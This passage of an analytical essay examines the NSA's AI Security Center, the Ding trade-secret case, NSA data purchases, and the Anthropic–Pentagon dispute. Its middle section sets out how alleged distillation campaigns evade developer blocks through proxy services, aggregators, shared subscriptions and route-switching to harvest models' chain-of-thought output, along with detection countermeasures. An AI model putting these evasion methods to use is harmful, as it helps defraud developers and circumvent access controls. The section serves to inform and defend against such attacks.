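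The AISC published its next major joint guide on AI, which covers data security, on May 22, 2025, seven weeks after Haugh's removal. NSA (2025) lists three risks: data from unreliable suppliers, data that someone has maliciously changed, and "data drift," in which the data a model receives in use gradually diverges from its training data. The recommended defenses include digital signatures and records of where data came from. These help an organization trust its data but do little to keep a thief from copying a model. The NSA again addressed the guide especially to the Department of Defense, national security systems and the defense industry.

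### Objections to the partnership

Companies could decline to work with the NSA or ignore its warnings. Kristina Walter, who ran the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times that partners could do what they wanted with the NSA's information. That freedom makes companies more willing to join, but it also makes the country's protection depend on each company's decisions. The partnership was also selective, and Walter said that the choice of AI partners depended on their effect on national security. She would not name them. Smaller developers would have had to rely mostly on the public guidance.

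She rejected the suggestion that working with the NSA would make companies targets. She said foreign states were attacking these companies anyway because they mattered to the economy and national security. This is plausible for the largest AI developers. She also said that her center's work with companies had no role in offensive cyber operations.

Distrust of the NSA as a surveillance agency is harder to answer, and it delayed Haugh's appointment. On November 30, 2023, Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon placed a hold on the nomination, which prevents a quick vote, until the NSA disclosed whether it was buying Americans' location data and web browsing records. In *Nomination of Lieutenant General Timothy Haugh*, Wyden (2023) told the Senate that he "must regretfully object" to the promotion. Wyden did not object to Haugh's qualifications, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrat says he’ll block vote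 on new NSA, Cyber Command chief*.

The hold led Nakasone to confirm, in a letter dated December 11, that the NSA bought browsing data from brokers without warrants, as Engadget's *NSA admits to buying Americans’ web browsing data from brokers without warrants* reported. The Senate confirmed Haugh that month. Wyden (2024) wrote to the director of national intelligence that the Pentagon had given him the information in March 2021 but refused to let him publish it, although it was unclassified, until after the hold.

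The purchases began before Haugh became director, and the data came from brokers rather than from the NSA's corporate partners. The episode shows that the NSA kept quiet for years about a practice many Americans would object to, but it isn't evidence that the agency misused what companies gave it. That secrecy matters to AI companies because the server logs that reveal an intruder may also contain customers' private conversations with a chatbot. Haugh had told senators that information from companies also informs the NSA's foreign intelligence work. Mammen, Kline and Wall call the protection of private information "paramount," but they are mainly discussing the AI the government adopts. A clear public limit on what the NSA may do with partners' data would address AI companies' concern better.

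The dispute has continued under Haugh's successor, Joshua Rudd. In *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*, Wyden (2026) opposed Rudd partly because he would not commit to the NSA's past policy of not buying Americans' location data.

Other critics wanted the government to do more. A 2025 opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that companies can't protect their most advanced internal models from China on their own, and warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about these models than American officials do. Some of its proposals, such as faster sharing of classified and unclassified intelligence, resemble what the AISC was already trying to do. It goes further in proposing that the government publish guidance specifically for unreleased models and put one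 agency in charge of helping the AI industry, with security services tailored to developers. Companies would also set up their own center for sharing threat information. Having one responsible agency would solve the problem of remit, since commercial labs with no connection to defense would also know where to turn.

Congress has acted on the request for guidance. U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced in November 2025 by Sens. Todd Young and Mark Kelly, would have the AISC write advice on protecting model weights, vetting employees and countering espionage. It expressly covers advanced AI developed by private companies and would require the NSA's director to interview experts and visit the places where developers build their models. A month later, a related requirement became law in the annual defense act. According to Emerging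 Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA's director must now produce guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The requirement applies mainly to the government, and companies can choose whether to follow the advice.

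## What has happened to the threat and the partnership since Haugh left?

Public evidence that people take American AI technology for use in China has grown since Haugh's removal in April 2025. Most of it concerns one dishonest employee and many customers who hid their identities. There is still little public evidence of foreign hackers breaking into an AI company and copying its model weights, which is the kind of theft a signals intelligence agency is best placed to warn about. The White House has told security agencies to help protect AI developers, and the NSA is reorganizing around AI and China, but the government has also publicly fought with one of the developers whose cooperation it needs.

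### An engineer at Google

On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts each of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The jurors deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The trade secrets covered hardware and software for training and running AI models: Google's custom chips, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and the network cards that connect them. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer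 of a Chinese startup and then founded his own company in China. He pitched investors on an AI supercomputer adapted from Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. His lawyers said that he never used, transferred or sold them.

On August 20, less than seven months after Ding's conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft counts stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, while theft of trade secrets does not. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach international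 standards of computing power. They also said he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Chhabria found this insufficient, writing that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give its officials the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

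On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller (2026) reported. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The FBI had called the January verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, so the government has lost its leading example of AI espionage for a foreign state. The case still shows that one employee could take a large amount of valuable material, but it only loosely fits Haugh's description of a deliberate Chinese campaign. A government that rewards people for bringing technology home may benefit from thefts it never ordered. Google's loss is the same whether or not a government ordered the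 theft, but an engineer acting on his own ambition leaves an intelligence agency with fewer official communications to intercept.

### Six companies accused of distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the government's broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Haugh had spoken in general terms, but the three agencies named the American models involved and accused six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

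American developers restrict access from China, so the accused companies go through intermediaries. These include proxy services known as "transfer stations," cloud providers, and aggregators that offer many developers' models and automatically obscure who is asking. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When a developer blocks one path, the companies' software switches to another, and they check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. They especially want a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because this can teach another model to reason through similar problems.

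A developer can find such a campaign only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request could look harmless, but the repetition of similar requests on a large scale revealed the campaign.

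The agencies recommend three measures:

- Developers should look for suspicious accounts and prompts, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.
- They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less.
- Developers, cloud providers and aggregators should compare what they see, because each may have only a small part of a campaign.

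Altering answers is the riskiest of these. If a developer misidentifies a customer, an innocent hospital or engineering firm could receive worse answers without knowing it. Refusing service is more obvious, but a customer refused by mistake can complain.

The advisory is good evidence that the three agencies believe large-scale distillation took place, but parts of it are hard to assess. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and cite its scale and sophistication. The total they give is in the billions of tokens, while DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. A small amount of excellent reasoning data, used late in training, can improve a model considerably, so the agencies could be right to call distillation the "core", but the total alone isn't enough to support that claim.

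Some of the details are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But R1 came out in January 2025, months before GPT-5 (August) and Sonnet 4.5 (September). The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, but OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot did not need a disguised account to use it. These problems are a reason to treat the lists with some caution, but they don't undermine the whole accusation.

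The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered or organized them. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations on September 9, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

It is also uncertain how much warnings will achieve. The White House had already promised to share intelligence about distillation with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan would frighten Chinese labs. Distillation makes the labs' development cheaper and faster, and public criticism from Washington does them little harm by comparison.

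### Hackers and stolen weights

The case for network intrusion as a threat rests mostly on inference. Salt Typhoon showed that Chinese hackers have the skill and persistence to break into well-defended American organizations, and model weights would be valuable to them. At a House hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies." That is a reasonable judgment about motive, but he was not describing a known break-in.

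The intrusions that the NSA reports publicly tend to have victims outside the AI industry. On August 26, 2026, it joined the FBI and the Cyber National Mission Force, which Haugh once led, in warning about a Chinese-linked group called QTFY. The advisory's title names the military and critical infrastructure as the group's targets (NSA, 2026).

The scale of the distillation is weak evidence that Chinese companies lack a steady supply of stolen American weights, because a company that could run a copy of Claude on its own machines would have less reason to manage thousands of false accounts. But Chinese intelligence might hold stolen weights and keep them from commercial companies, and a theft could also go unnoticed or stay secret. RAND's experts said that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about never became public, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no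 theft has happened.

### What could the NSA detect?

The NSA still has its clearest advantage against network intrusion, and early warning matters more as attacks get faster. Nakasone, citing the security company CrowdStrike, said that intruders took hours to move from the first machine they entered to others when he became NSA director in 2018, and an average of 29 minutes in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). The NSA must first decide what it can declassify, so it will rarely be able to help a company within 29 minutes, and most of its help has to come before the intrusion.

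Ding's theft would have been much harder for the NSA to catch. He was an employee of an American company, and he first moved the files to an account on Google's own cloud service. Foreign intelligence might have picked up his dealings with Chinese investors or his application to the talent plan, but he had already finished copying by the time he applied in late 2023. Google detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web, and the FBI investigated. Better internal monitoring would probably have done more to protect Google than a warning from the NSA.

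Developers have the account records, payment details and prompts used in distillation, while the NSA may be able to learn who operates a transfer station abroad, which companies buy from it and what they do with the answers. The advisory contains some details of this kind, such as which abilities each company wanted, but it does not identify which came from intelligence and which from the American developers. Intelligence is most useful for connecting anonymous accounts to a particular company. Developers still have to block the accounts themselves, and a blocked customer can quickly return under another name.

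### A new name and a new structure

The NSA now calls the AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The change probably follows from an executive order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The NSA still defines the center's subject in nearly the same words Nakasone used in 2023, so the new name doesn't signal a focus on machines smarter than people.

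The NSA is also reorganizing more broadly, beyond the center. On September 13 The Washington Post reported that the agency was creating five organizations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, each under a newly elevated "mission director." According to Otto, Nakasone said on October 6 that the overhaul was "probably necessary" but that its success would depend on how the agency carried it out.

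AI companies have a practical interest in where the center ends up. It has been part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center from the start, but AI and cybersecurity would now have separate organizations, and China's theft of AI arguably concerns three of the five. A developer could benefit from all three if their leaders cooperate, but otherwise may have to explain the same incident to each.

Staffing could be harder to fix than organizational structure. Nakasone said the average age in the government's national security workforce was 47, and 13.5 percent could retire immediately. The government must also compete with private companies for technical staff, including AI developers, who want many of the same people the NSA needs to understand their models.

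The NSA's current leaders talk about China in stronger terms than Haugh usually did. Tim Kosiba, the deputy director, told the TechNet Augusta conference in August 2026 that the competition was "a race we absolutely must win," according to AFCEA's *NSA Motivated by Threat Posed by China* (2026). He said that Chinese companies had given Iran satellite-based intelligence that helped it strike American bases. Breaking Defense's *'Hot competition'* (2026) reports that he also warned that adversaries were developing AI to penetrate American networks, and said of the AI competition, "We can't fall behind, not even for a moment."

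Like Haugh, Kosiba focused mainly on how well the United States uses AI. Neither account of his speech mentions theft from AI developers. He said the NSA was trying to make it "easier, I won't say easy" for companies to work with the agency, partly through agreements that avoid many of the usual contracting rules. These agreements should help the NSA buy technology quickly, but they help developers protect their secrets only if the same flexibility extends to clearances, warnings and technical assistance.

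### Calls for a new approach to counterintelligence

The White House has given the security agencies firmer instructions than they had under Haugh. An executive order on AI security, issued on June 2, 2026, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries" and to work with private companies on security (Federal Register, 2026). A national security memorandum on AI followed four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the two as a turn toward caution by an administration that had at first left AI companies relatively unrestricted.

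Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on July 21 that this was not enough. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" the threat. He said it fell behind after the September 11 attacks, when the government moved resources to counterterrorism and away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American companies. Cilluffo wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence altogether, because much of what foreign spies now want is in private hands.

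Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, expected AI to change counterintelligence, for example by helping analysts detect human spies. He also criticized the Trump administration for loosening restrictions on chip exports to China. A stolen model is of limited use without chips to run it, so selling China more chips partly undermines the effort to keep it from getting American models, though the administration may think the sales have other benefits.

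The witnesses had left the government posts that gave them access to current intelligence, so they may have underestimated what the agencies were doing in secret. But Defense One pointed to a publicly verifiable gap. Recent executive orders on quantum computing require the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect quantum research from foreign spying. The White House has asked national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but has not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework for it.

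Such a framework for AI would need to make someone responsible for stopping insiders as well as hackers. The FBI is the obvious choice for cases like Ding's, and the NSA could contribute what it learns abroad. The government would also have to avoid driving away Chinese-born researchers by treating them all as risks.

An AI threat fusion center would go further than occasional meetings by giving companies and government analysts a standing office where they combine their information. It would be particularly useful for detecting distillation. One developer might see a few hundred odd accounts, a cloud provider might see the payments, and the NSA might know who runs the proxy service. Together they could identify a campaign that none would recognize alone. But the developers compete with one another, and their records contain customers' private conversations. A center could limit the harm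 to privacy by collecting account patterns and technical details and leaving out conversations wherever possible. It would also need rules on whether agencies could use the information for other purposes.

### The fight with Anthropic

Those rules matter more after the government's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic supplied AI to the Pentagon but refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for all lawful purposes. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk." Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined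 to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use Claude in either of the ways Anthropic feared, and that a private company should not decide which lawful military operations could go ahead. This was a serious argument, because a commander who relies on a tool needs to know that its supplier won't withdraw it during a crisis. But the Pentagon could have addressed that worry by ending the contract and buying from someone else. Instead, it labeled Anthropic a security risk, which also threatened the company's business with other military suppliers and showed other developers that they might lose business if they disagreed with the government.

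The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a developer that reports a suspected break-in to the agency is giving sensitive information about its weaknesses to the department that penalized Anthropic. The subject of the dispute, mass surveillance, makes this worse because many people already associate it with the NSA, and the agency's purchases of Americans' browsing data had shown that "lawful" can cover more than the public expects. By August the NSA was also seeking access to all the leading models, so a company might reasonably wonder whether talking to the agency about protecting its model would lead to a discussion of handing it over.

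The dispute does not seem to have ended all cooperation. The White House's promise to share intelligence included Anthropic, and Claude is the only family of models that the September advisory lists as a target of all six Chinese companies. Some of the advisory's information about Claude may have come directly from Anthropic, though the company had also published its own findings. Developers have a strong interest in reporting distillation because they want the government to act against their rivals. They have less reason to volunteer an embarrassing security failure, especially one that the Pentagon could cite as evidence that they are unreliable suppliers.
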